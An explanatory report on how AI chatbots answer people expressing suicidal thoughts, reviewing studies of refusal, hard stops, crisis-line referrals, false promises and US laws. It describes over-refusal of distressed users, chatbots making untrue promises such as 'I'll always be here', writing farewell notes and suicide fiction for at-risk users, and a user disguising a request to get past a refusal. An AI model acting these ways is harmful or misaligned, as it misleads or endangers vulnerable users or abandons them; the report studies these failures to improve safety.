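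A chatbot has the advantage of being available at two in the morning, when most people are asleep. But being there for someone usually includes noticing when they go quiet. In June 2025, Shamblin's parents saw that his phone had not moved for days and asked the police to check on him, whereas ChatGPT could only answer when he wrote to it. A chatbot can also become unavailable without warning, because services fail, companies retire models, and a hard stop may end the conversation just when the user says how bad things are.

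The allegations concern GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models did better in Transluce's tests. Evaluators could still miss this kind of promise. Goel and colleagues' judge reasonably counted "I'm here to listen" as an invitation to keep talking but had no separate label for "I'll always be here".

### Secrecy

Suicide prevention courses commonly teach friends, teachers and other helpers never to promise to keep someone's suicidal thoughts secret. The helper may need to tell somebody, and the person could lose trust in a helper who breaks the promise. Clinicians usually explain at the start of treatment when they would have to break confidentiality.

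Another reason for a chatbot not to promise secrecy is that it doesn't control who reads the conversation. That depends on the company's policies, any alerts the user or a parent has switched on, and sometimes a court. Relatives may also get into the account, as Shamblin's mother did after his death. But a chatbot that claims it must report the user, when it has no way to, may frighten them into silence.

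### A rule about promises

One instruction in Goel and colleagues' protocol deals with most of these problems. At every level of concern, the chatbot must never claim that it has contacted or alerted anyone, or that it will, and must never promise confidentiality or outcomes, such as "it will get better". Shamblin wrote in June that he already knew things would "eventually get better" in some regard, but asked what would happen if he had to face the same thing again later.

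The full protocol made risky replies much rarer, but the models received all of its rules together, so the study can't show how much this rule contributed.

The rule also needs some adjustment. The same protocol has the chatbot describe 988 as confidential, which is a promise on the crisis line's behalf. Crisis lines sometimes send emergency services without the caller's consent when they believe a life is in immediate danger. And if a product can alert someone, a complete ban on mentioning it would hide something the user needs to know. ChatGPT accurately tells users that it "may" notify their trusted contact, since reviewers decide whether to send the alert.

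A better rule would be for a chatbot to describe only what the system around it can do. The company has to tell the model which alerts or helplines the app provides, because the model has no other source for that information. The replies in the last column are illustrations and have not been tested in any trial.

| Tempting reply | What may make it false | A more accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll always be here for you" | The service may fail, and it may have no way to check on the user | "You can write to me at any hour, but I can't check on you. Who could?" |
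| "This stays between us" | Staff, relatives or a court may read the conversation | "I can't promise that nobody else will see this" |
| "Someone is on their way" | The chatbot has no means of sending anyone | "I can't send anyone. Can you call 988 now, or ask someone to sit with you while you do?" |
| "It will get better" | Nobody knows this | "An urge this strong often eases, even when the problems are still there" |

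Some promises may be worth making, such as a promise to check in later. In several of the studies that favoured safety plans, a clinician promised to phone afterwards and often did. An app could promise a message at nine the next morning and send it. Those studies tested calls from people, so they don't show that an automatic message would help. The company would also have to decide what to do if the user didn't answer.

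## When should a chatbot refuse, and what does refusal do to the user?

A model trained to turn down harmful requests can easily fail to distinguish a request for dangerous information from an expression of suicidal feelings, because both are about suicide. If a user asks how she could harm herself and the chatbot declines to tell her, it is refusing a dangerous request. If she writes only "I don't want to be here any more" and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss the subject, it is refusing to talk to her, although she has asked for nothing dangerous.

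### Information about methods

The case for refusing to describe methods rests mostly on means restriction, which makes it harder for people to get the things they might use to kill themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz count it among the evidence-based ways of protecting people at risk. Where governments have made a common and very dangerous means harder to obtain, deaths from it have usually fallen. In several well-studied cases total suicides fell too, so many people did not switch to another method. Because crises pass, even an hour's delay may be enough for the urge to ease.

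Those studies concern physical access, and applying them to information requires a further inference. Much of what a chatbot would refuse to say is available elsewhere, so a refusal probably protects fewer people than moving a dangerous object out of reach. But a refusal also takes away nothing that Ruth needs. A chatbot can also do things that a search engine can't. In a 2025 test reported by PBS, researchers posed as teenagers, and ChatGPT wrote farewell notes for them. Nearly half the time, it volunteered further material. One critic pointed out that it could turn scattered information into a plan made for one person.

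Some users will get around a refusal. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who did so while suicidal by disguising his request. A company therefore can't rely on refusal as its only protection.

The chatbot can refuse in one sentence, then use the rest of its reply to ask Ruth whether she is in danger now and help her ring Denise. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest Claude models replied appropriately to about 99% of single messages with a clear risk, such as a request for methods from someone in crisis. The same models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless messages, such as those about research on suicide prevention. Anthropic wrote the test messages itself, so the results show only that a model can tell clear cases apart. Anthropic also tested longer conversations, counting both refusing too much and revealing too much as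 faults. Its two larger models replied appropriately in 86% and 78% of those scenarios.

### Farewell notes and fiction

Clinicians treat writing a farewell note as preparation for a suicide attempt, so a request for help with one is a warning sign. A chatbot that improves the wording is treating a possible emergency as a writing task. That is a reason to refuse, even though a note is not a means of suicide. It is unknown whether help with a note makes an attempt more likely. Ruth may mostly want her brother to know how bad things have been, and a chatbot could offer to help her tell him that tonight.

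Most of the models that Transluce tested with simulated users were too willing to help with farewell notes, fiction about suicide and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike, so the test requests are probably more realistic than ones researchers invent unaided.

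A single reply often encouraged the user to seek support and then supplied the harmful note or story anyway. Transluce regards this as progress, because older models were more likely to supply such material without expressing any concern. But an evaluator who checks only whether a reply includes a crisis line will pass some replies that should fail.

Fiction is harder to judge than a farewell note because novelists, students and bereaved people have good reasons to write about suicide, and refusing them all would help nobody. But someone can also use fiction to describe their own plans. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that during the research a friend had shown her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them. The fiction included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

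The chatbot therefore has to consider what the user said earlier as well as the latest request. If Ruth has described her debts and her wish to be dead, and then asks for a story about a warehouse worker who gives up, the chatbot should ask Ruth about herself before it writes any of the story. The replies below are untested illustrations.

| What Ruth writes | What to decline | What the chatbot can still do |
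|---|---|---|
| "How could I do it?" | All information about methods | Ask whether she is in danger now, and help her call 988 or Denise |
| "Write a goodbye letter to my brother" | The letter | Ask what has happened tonight, and help her tell him how bad things are |
| "Write a story about a woman like me who gives up" | The story, for now | Tell her that it sounds close to her own life, and ask about that |
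| "I don't want to be here any more" | Nothing | Ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself |

### Does talking about suicide make it more likely?

Research on people gives little support to the fear that asking directly about suicide puts the idea into someone's head, a fear that might lead a company to prefer that its chatbot avoid the subject. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues for the conclusion that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Later meta-analyses have also found no harm on average.

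In these studies, mostly clinicians and researchers asked the questions, and they could follow up if an answer worried them. The results are averages, so a question may still upset some people. They also cover only questions about suicide, so they don't support letting a chatbot describe methods or agree that life is hopeless. But they remove the main argument for silence, which was already weak when the user had raised the subject.

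Refusing to talk may itself do harm. Judd and colleagues cite research on stigma, which found that people who expect to be rejected for a mental illness hide it and are less likely to stay in treatment. They suggest that a user might react to a chatbot's withdrawal in the same way. This is plausible, particularly for someone who chose a chatbot because they expected it not to judge them. But a user may also mind being turned away by software less than by a friend. Studies of refusal so far have measured chatbots' replies rather than users' reactions, so they don't show which reaction is more common.

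### Sympathy without an invitation to continue

Judd and colleagues looked for a milder kind of withdrawal than refusal. In July 2025 they asked 43 American mental health professionals, three of them trainees, to play fictional clients in conversations with a chatbot. In each conversation, the professionals sent seven messages in their own words, each introducing one risk factor, such as a past suicide attempt, hopelessness or a stressful event. After every reply, they recorded whether the chatbot had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, suggested a specific service, and invited the client to say more.

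In the 829 replies rated, the model almost always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited further talk in 14%. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on, and by the seventh message the model was only 16% as likely to give one as at the first. For a message about past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell to 0.8%, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 3.5%.

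The model became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation continued. In its first reply, it did so in about 85% of cases when a client mentioned past self-harm, but in only 27% when a client mentioned past suicidal thoughts. By the seventh message, a client would therefore tend to get a reply that recognised the danger, expressed sympathy and recommended help, but did nothing more.

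Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk. But every message added exactly one risk factor, so the design can't separate the effect of more risk from the effect of a longer conversation. The model might also have offered fewer invitations in a seven-message conversation about moving house. A comparison with conversations of the same length on a harmless subject would have shown whether it did.

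The study also tested only one model, OLMo-2-32b. Judd and colleagues chose it because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and code, so other researchers can investigate its behaviour. It did about as well on academic tests as GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time. Few of the people who confide in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will use OLMo, and those products have different training and extra safeguards. The 14% figure therefore shows that a model can behave this way, but is weak evidence of how often users encounter the behaviour. Only one therapist rated each reply, and the conversations used five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors.

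*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 newer chatbots, run in September 2026. About 73% of first replies asked whether the user was safe. When the simulated user then turned down outside help, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies. The script encouraged these offers by including the line "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", so the figures aren't directly comparable with Judd's. Still, they make it unlikely that OLMo-2-32b's near-silence is typical of current chatbots.

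### Fewer refusals, but not safer replies

If refusing to talk is a fault, one remedy is to make models refuse less. Goel and colleagues tested whether that would be enough. They gave eight models people's posts about suicide or self-harm, and an AI judge rated the replies in two ways.

The judge first checked whether the model had refused. It counted outright refusals and replies that gave only a referral, a disclaimer or generic text without responding to what the person had written. A referral that came with a real response did not count. The judge then checked each reply for 29 possible faults, including ignoring what the writer had said, stigmatising them, giving wrong information, agreeing with harmful beliefs and claiming too much certainty. Goel and colleagues called a reply risky if it had at least one fault.

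Each model answered every post under four conditions: with the post alone, with labels added, with the protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and with both the labels and the protocol. For the Reddit posts, the labels named themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the others, they marked the post as being about self-harm.

When given only the post, the small model Phi-4-mini refused between 21% and 28% of posts, depending on their source, Llama-3.1-8B between 10% and 19%, and GPT-4o-mini between 3% and 7%. The other five models rarely refused, but many of their replies were still risky. The most common fault was inattention to what the person had written.

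The labels made the models refuse less often but did not make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Risky replies to these posts also rose significantly for three other models and fell significantly for none. When Gemma-3-27B was given the labels for posts from X, it ignored the writer's message about half as often as it did without them. But the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%, because it recommended irrelevant or unreliable services and urged emergency action where the post did not call for it.

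The protocol worked much better. Alone, it significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and set of posts, and it also reduced refusals among the models that had refused most. With the labels added, it significantly reduced risky replies in all 24.

| Posts | Number | Risky replies, post alone | Risky replies, labels and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts | 1,504 | 17.8–63.9% | 1.9–3.3% |
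| Social-media posts collected for research on detecting self-harm | 1,500 | 13.4–45.8% | 2.7–6.1% |
| Posts on X labelled as self-harm | 243 | 14.8–24.3% | 2.1–6.6% |

Each range runs from the best of the eight models to the worst. The worst model with the protocol did better than the best model without it. Experiments on the models' internal activity suggest that they refuse suicidal users partly through the same process they use to refuse harmful requests. The experiments also suggest that suppressing this process increases engagement but often makes the replies riskier.

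This is probably because a label identifies what the message is about but not how to answer it. The protocol covers both, instructing the model to acknowledge the person, ask about immediate safety and name sources of support. Developers who only train a model to refuse less may therefore get a chatbot that says more and makes different mistakes.

These results probably make the protocol look better than it is. Some researchers worked on both the protocol and the list of faults, so a model that followed the protocol would tend to do well on the list. A reply can also avoid all 29 faults and still be of little use, especially since the protocol rules out coping exercises for users in crisis. The eight models, most of them small, answered single posts, and the posters never wrote back. No one asked suicidal people how the models' replies would have affected them.

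A reply can also engage too warmly. When the simulated user in the study by Nepal and colleagues said they would rather keep talking, Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." ChatGPT had told Zane Shamblin something similar a year earlier. But Claude also asked about the user's safety, so its reply was clearly not a refusal.

### Should a chatbot ever end the conversation?

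The most complete form of refusal is a hard stop, in which the chatbot ends the conversation. In 2025, Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, and colleagues described hard stops as a common safeguard. In a passage that Saltz and Leibowicz quote, McBain's group wrote that referring people to a hotline may help, but that cutting off the interaction could be seen as "a missed opportunity".

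McBain had some reason to think chatbots could do more. Earlier that year, his team had tested how well models could judge whether a reply to a suicidal person was appropriate. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reported that Claude did better than people who had just completed suicide intervention training, and better than psychiatrists in earlier studies. McBain still warned that models could not replace crisis lines or professional care. Judging a reply is easier than writing one, so the result could not show that the models were ready to talk to people in crisis.

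The best argument for hard stops is that nobody can be sure how a model will respond, whereas a fixed message won't promise help that isn't coming, write a farewell note or get worse over a long conversation. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the company Mpathic tested six major models in May 2026. The leading ones mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually.

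But a hard stop works only if the system recognises the danger. It would end the conversation when Ruth says plainly that she wants to die, which current models handle best, and let it continue when she only hints at it, which they handle worst. Hard stops would be more useful for blocking what a model might write hours after a plain disclosure, once its safeguards have weakened, although a company could also switch to a more cautious model.

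Hard stops would also cut off many people who are in no danger, because most users a classifier flags may have no suicidal plans.

Companies also have a legal motive for refusing. Families are suing over what chatbots wrote to people who later died, and Florida has filed its own suit against OpenAI. A lawyer may well prefer a short, company-approved message to an unpredictable reply from a model. Clinicians once recorded no-suicide contracts for a similar reason. But a hard stop could also count against a company. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that abandoning someone in a crisis may itself be a harm. Nepal and colleagues note that since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A chatbot can make that referral and continue the conversation. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*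 includes among its unsolved problems legal requirements that may contradict one another or lack evidence.

The argument is strongest for minors, who may find it harder to recognise bad advice. Common Sense Media (2025) found that when chatbots missed warning signs in simulated teenagers, they kept offering general advice instead of urgently directing the teenagers to professional help. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes another study with simulated teenagers, in which general-purpose chatbots failed to refer them to appropriate services in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, did worse on all five of the study's measures, including empathy and recognising when someone needed professional care.

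That last result is also a reason for caution about hard stops. A teenager whom ChatGPT or Gemini cuts off may go to a parent, or to a companion app that handles the conversation less well. Teenagers could also learn which words end a conversation and stop using them, much as patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid being kept in hospital. Nobody knows how often any of these things happens. A rule for minors would also miss those who give a false age.

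For some adults, too, the chatbot is the only help they will accept at that moment, because they have never sought treatment or fear that a crisis line will send the police. A chatbot can stop a dangerous task without ending the conversation. It can stop writing the story or the letter, refuse to resume it, and still answer when Ruth writes again. A hard stop is clearly better than a chatbot that encourages suicide, but current models seldom do so.

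Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end conversations, mainly when a user is persistently abusive or keeps asking for harmful material. Anthropic instructs Claude not to do this when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). Otherwise, Claude may end a chat if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user. The user can start a new conversation immediately.

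*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the exception still applied in October 2026, when Anthropic announced a ban on sustained cruelty to its models and said it would enforce the ban with the same tool. Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't check how well the exception works. The exception depends on Claude noticing the risk, which may be hardest when someone in crisis is insulting Claude. The word "imminent" also leaves room for Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user who wishes to be dead but has no plan to act.

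## Is giving the number of a crisis line enough?

Nearly every company's chatbot gives suicidal users the number of a crisis line. Callers tend to be less distressed at the end of a call than at the start. But many people who see a number never call it, and there seem to be no published figures on how many chatbot users do.

### What a call achieves

Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, reviewed 33 studies and found some support for crisis lines, but they judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. About half looked only at the call or chat itself, and some of these compared the caller's state at the start and end. In one, raters listened to 100 taped calls to an Australian children's helpline and found that suicidal thoughts had eased by the end, although 14% of the callers were still suicidal. *Low-threshold secondary and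 tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of phone lines, all reporting less suicidal distress after the call.

People probably call when they feel worst, so some would have felt calmer half an hour later anyway. The results also depend on what researchers measure, because a caller can feel less alone without changing their plans. Observers of 1,206 calls in Quebec rated how close each caller was to acting on suicidal thoughts. The rating fell during 16% of calls, rose during about 8% and stayed the same in the rest.

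The best trial in Hoffberg's review tested a training course for counsellors, which centres in the American national network introduced at different times. Observers listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller would become less suicidal during the call were 74% higher with counsellors who had taken the course. So what the counsellor does seems to matter, but the trial did not compare calling with not calling.

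In an American study of crisis line calls from 2003 and 2004, counsellors did not ask half of the callers about suicidal thoughts, and about 16% of calls fell below minimum standards. In four calls, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead with suicide. The crisis line network has since raised its standards, but a referral from a chatbot does not guarantee a good call.

There is less evidence about typed conversations, which chatbot users may prefer. Only three of the 33 studies covered online chat and none covered text messages. In one study of Dutch chat logs, about a fifth of users seemed to feel better by the end and a third did not.

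In two follow-up studies, fewer than half of callers acted on a referral, even after talking with a trained counsellor. In one, researchers reached about half of 1,617 callers roughly two weeks later. Their distress had fallen further, but only a third of those referred to mental health services had made or kept an appointment. In the other, 42% of callers had followed through on a referral. People are probably no more likely to act on a phone number at the end of a chatbot's reply.

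### Why an effect on deaths is hard to show

Crisis lines attract people who are already at high risk. Hoffberg and colleagues report that users of a Hong Kong helpline for older people died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of the city's other older residents. The helpline probably did not cause this, since lonely and ill people are more likely to call one. Many lines are also anonymous, so researchers can't find out what happened to callers later. And researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people at random to go without a crisis line.

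Researchers can instead look at deaths across a whole country. The United States replaced its ten-digit national crisis line number with 988 in July 2022. HealthDay's *launch of 988 lifeline tied to drop in suicides* (2026) describes a study by Patel, Liu and Jena that compared suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 with the number expected from earlier trends. By the end of 2024, there had been about 4,400 fewer deaths than expected, or 11%. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) adds that the gap was 18% in the states that used 988 most, as one would expect if the line saved lives. But those states may also have better mental health services.

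A rough calculation suggests that 988 is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use the line. If a fifth used it and were at average risk, 988 would have to prevent more than half of the deaths among them to reduce all deaths by 11%. The old number already existed, so only the additional or better calls count. But callers may be at higher than average risk, in which case 988 could achieve the same reduction by helping a smaller share of them.

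Estimates of 988's effect also depend on the trend expected without it. American suicide deaths at all ages peaked in 2022, the year 988 began, and fell for the next two years, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). If deaths had been about to fall for other reasons, a projection based on earlier years would still have made 988 look effective. In 2025 deaths rose by nearly 250 while contacts with 988 kept growing. Deaths might have risen more without 988, so the increase doesn't show that it fails.

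### Do people call the number?

The best evidence on whether people use a referral comes from Koko, the service that Claude's banner now links to. In 2017 Koko ran an app on which users helped one another think differently about stressful situations. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users whose posts had been flagged as a possible crisis. Morris co-founded Koko.

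The app showed all of them a list of crisis services. It then asked about half of them, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 22% answered "very likely". Those who gave any other answer saw a menu of reasons for not calling and could tap any reason for a short reply.

| Reason for not using the services | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53% |
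| Don't want police called | 43% |
| Thoughts too intense | 31% |
| Don't trust professionals | 20% |
| Don't have a phone | 14% |

Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 49% of the group that had been asked about their reasons said yes, compared with 40% of the group that had seen only the list. But 59% of users never answered. If none of them used a service, the figures are 21% and 16%, and about 23 people would have to see the extra questions for one more to seek help.

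These figures are users' own reports, and some are puzzling. About 41% of the people who had told Koko they were not in crisis later said they had used a crisis service. They may have hidden a real crisis at first, as Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest, or some may have clicked "yes" without having used one. Every group in the trial received a list, so the trial can't show how many people used a service because they saw it.

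A later Dutch trial did not find the same benefit. Van der Burgt and colleagues worked with a national helpline whose website offers a test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of people who take it have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (2024), the team randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe thoughts and little wish to call to two groups. Everyone chose a reason for not calling. One half then read a reply to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half read general advice.

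Among the 772 people who finished the Dutch trial, 33% of those who read a tailored reply clicked through to the helpline, compared with 36% of those who read general advice. Those who read the tailored reply did say they were slightly more likely to call later than the other group did. Koko measured use after several hours, so both results could be right if people need time to decide. But the Dutch trial is stronger evidence about the immediate effect because it recorded what people did.

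In both Dutch groups, far more people clicked through than the website's usual 10%. Even if everyone who dropped out is counted as not clicking, the figures are 20% and 24%. The trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", whereas visitors normally had to find the contact page themselves. This layout, or being asked why they didn't want to call, may have led more people to click. People who volunteer for a study may also be more willing to click. A company could test these explanations cheaply by varying the banner at random and counting how many users open a chat with a counsellor.

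The two trials support having a chatbot ask what might stop the user from calling, though they don't show that any particular answer works. If Ruth says she doesn't want the police at her door, the chatbot can address that fear. Koko told users that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases, but that reassurance is less accurate for the people in most danger. Hoffberg and colleagues cite a study of 491 callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Emergency services were sent to about a quarter of them without their cooperation. The chatbot could truthfully tell Ruth that crisis lines rarely do this overall, but that it can happen when a counsellor thinks someone's life is in immediate danger.

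The most common reason Dutch respondents gave was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". A chatbot can easily reinforce this belief by saying the line is for emergencies. It could instead say that people call before their situation becomes an emergency, and offer to help Ruth decide what to say first.

### Warm handoffs

In a warm handoff, Ruth wouldn't have to make the call alone. The chatbot might open a chat with a crisis counsellor in the same window, pass on a short summary if she agreed, and stay in the chat until the counsellor replied. More than half of Koko's reluctant users said they just wanted to chat, so a handoff that let them keep typing might suit them better than a phone number.

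There is little evidence that a warm handoff helps suicidal chatbot users more than the number of a crisis line does. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Those handoffs were between health care workers, and the adolescents were not necessarily suicidal.

The American crisis line for veterans, a less direct comparison, can refer callers to suicide prevention coordinators in the same health system. Among 13,444 referred callers, 91% of those who had used the system before attended in person within a week, as did 71% of those who had not. These rates are much higher than the 33% and 42% in the follow-up studies of other lines. But most of the veterans were already patients, and they had a health service to go to. The connection between the services probably helped, but we can't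 tell from these figures how much.

Handoffs would also need enough counsellors. About 1.5 million ChatGPT users may show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If one in twenty contacted a crisis line, crisis lines would receive 3.9 million contacts a year from these users, spread across many countries. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* reports that 988 received 8.3 million contacts between June 2024 and July 2025. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) found that 988 received 15% more calls, texts and chats in March 2026 than a year earlier. A handoff that leaves Ruth waiting in a queue may be worse than a number she can try when she is ready, so a company that sends users to a crisis line could reasonably help to pay for it.

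### The standard reply resembles the contract group

A typical chatbot reply is sympathetic, lists crisis numbers and recommends professional help. In Bryan's trial at Fort Carson, soldiers who received a contract for safety got much the same from a social worker. Soldiers who also made a plan for what to do in a crisis were less likely to attempt suicide.

| | Contract group at Fort Carson | Typical chatbot reply |
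|---|---|---|
| Listening | A social worker, in person | Sympathetic text |
| Assessing risk | A clinical interview | What the user writes, sometimes with a question about safety |
| Crisis numbers | Yes | Yes, in the reply or a banner |
| Referral | Yes | Usually general advice to see a professional |
| A plan for the next crisis | No | Usually no, though Claude's banner links to Koko's planning tool |

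This comparison suggests that the standard reply leaves out something useful. Ruth may already know about 988 and still have no idea what to do if she can't face calling it. Saltz and Leibowicz likewise write that a referral such as "call 988" is not in itself a safety plan.

But the trial can't show how well the standard reply works, because every soldier got crisis numbers. The soldiers in the contract group were also assessed by a trained person who could act if they were in danger, so their care was better than a chatbot's reply in most respects. This small trial is a good reason to test adding a plan to the standard reply. But the plans came from conversations with social workers, so the trial isn't evidence that a plan from a chatbot would have the same effect.

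### How reliably chatbots refer

Older tests found serious gaps in referral. In the 2025 study of simulated teenagers, which covered 25 chatbots and 75 conversations, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer users to appropriate services in about a quarter of their conversations. Science News reports that only one of the study's three scenarios was about self-harm. The others were about sexual assault and drug use, so the overall failure rate may not apply to suicidal users.

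In another 2025 study, researchers sent increasingly worrying messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them made for mental health. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), none responded adequately. Twenty-three suggested emergency care, but 18 of those at first gave numbers for another country. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, describes a health chatbot whose crisis banner appeared in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts.

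Newer models do better. For *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's messages. An AI model drafted a checklist for each conversation, a clinician revised it, and three AI judges decided which items the final reply met. The tested models met every item about recognising the crisis in roughly two-thirds of conversations. In 35.3% of the conversations where they did so, they missed at least one item about resources, such as a particular crisis service or safety step.

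Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, TIME's article on the study, describes chatbots as frequently failing to refer users to resources. This overstates the problem. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with something missing and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. If that sample is typical, then out of every 100 conversations in which a model recognised the crisis:

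- about 65 included every resource on the checklist;
- 29 missed something but offered a route to human help in the last reply;
- 4 had offered one only in an earlier reply;
- 2 never offered one.

So most current models that fail do so because they don't give the right help for the situation. The median model met 70% of the checklist items on resources, weighted by importance, but only 46% of those on calming the crisis. Models did no better when the user was closer to acting.

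The scoring also favours long replies. The top-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. When the researchers adjusted for length, it fell from first place to seventh. Naming services takes space, so some of the extra length may be useful. But Ruth may not read 747 words at two in the morning, and a checklist can't show whether she would find the number or call it. The protocol that Goel and colleagues tested allows only about 150 words for someone in crisis.

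Models may also leave out resources because they prefer replies without them. Rein's team showed models one of their own replies next to a reply that satisfied an item they had missed. The models could usually tell which reply satisfied the item, but still preferred their own. Sometimes they may have been right, since a user who has just seen a crisis number may not need it again. In about a fifth of the longer conversations with something missing, the model had earlier offered a way to get help but left it out of its last reply.

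### Wrong and outdated numbers

A crisis line number for the wrong country can be worse than none, because someone who has finally decided to call may reach a number that doesn't work and not try again. A chatbot can ask which country the user is in, or the app can show local services from an up-to-date directory. DistressBench would not detect most of these errors, because it is in English and assumes American crisis services.

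Even a correct number can go out of date. From 2023, 988 offered a separate service for LGBTQ young people. The government ended it in July 2025 and, according to KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line* (2026), was restoring it in October 2026 under pressure from Congress. AJMC (2026) reports that the service had handled about a tenth of 988's contacts. Unless the company supplied current contact details, a model trained on older text might have sent a teenager to the closed service, and one trained later might fail to mention the service once it reopens.

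### What the law rewards

Since November 2025, New York law has required companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The referral must be part of a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the company must publish details of that protocol. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations,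 so it may cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Other states, including Illinois and New Mexico, have restricted what AI may do in mental health care, according to Scienceline. These restrictions may keep a chatbot from presenting itself as a therapist, but people will still tell general-purpose chatbots that they want to die.

The laws in New York and California mainly require a referral to a crisis service. A chatbot would probably meet the basic requirement if it apologised, gave Ruth a crisis number and ended the conversation. It would probably break the rule if it asked about her safety and helped her ring Denise but never mentioned a crisis line. Companies can build chatbots that give the number and also help in these other ways, but the laws give them little reason to improve the rest of the reply.

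California's annual count of referrals could also mislead. A company might report more referrals because it had more users in distress, because its classifier flagged too many people, or because it repeated the crisis line's number in every message. None of these would show that anyone got help. SB 243 also requires companies to report their protocols for prohibiting responses "about suicidal ideation or actions", which a cautious lawyer could read as a reason to stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all.

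A better measure would be how many users reached a counsellor. Companies could count how many users opened a chat or tapped to call, and crisis lines could count how many of those contacts they answered, without either sharing what the user had written. These counts would not show how many lives the referrals saved. Regulators could also ask companies to test whether the phone numbers they give work in the user's country.

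## Should a chatbot alert other people?

A crisis line's number helps only if the user contacts the line. If the user won't, the company behind the chatbot could tell a parent, a friend or the emergency services, with or without the user's agreement. Clinicians and crisis lines have long had to decide whether to alert others.

### When danger seems immediate

A clinician who thinks a patient may soon attempt suicide first looks for help the patient will accept, such as a relative who can stay overnight or a voluntary hospital admission. If the patient refuses everything, the clinician may break confidentiality and, in many countries, start the legal process for holding them in hospital.

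The American crisis line 988 has a similar rule. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper for the organisation that runs the line, explains that counsellors should contact emergency services only as a last resort. They may do so if someone at imminent risk can't or won't do anything to stay safe, or if a suicide attempt has already begun.

The crisis line network first wrote guidelines for these calls because counsellors had been doing too little. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened to calls that included 33 suicide attempts in progress. Emergency services went to only six of those callers. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did not try to send anyone.

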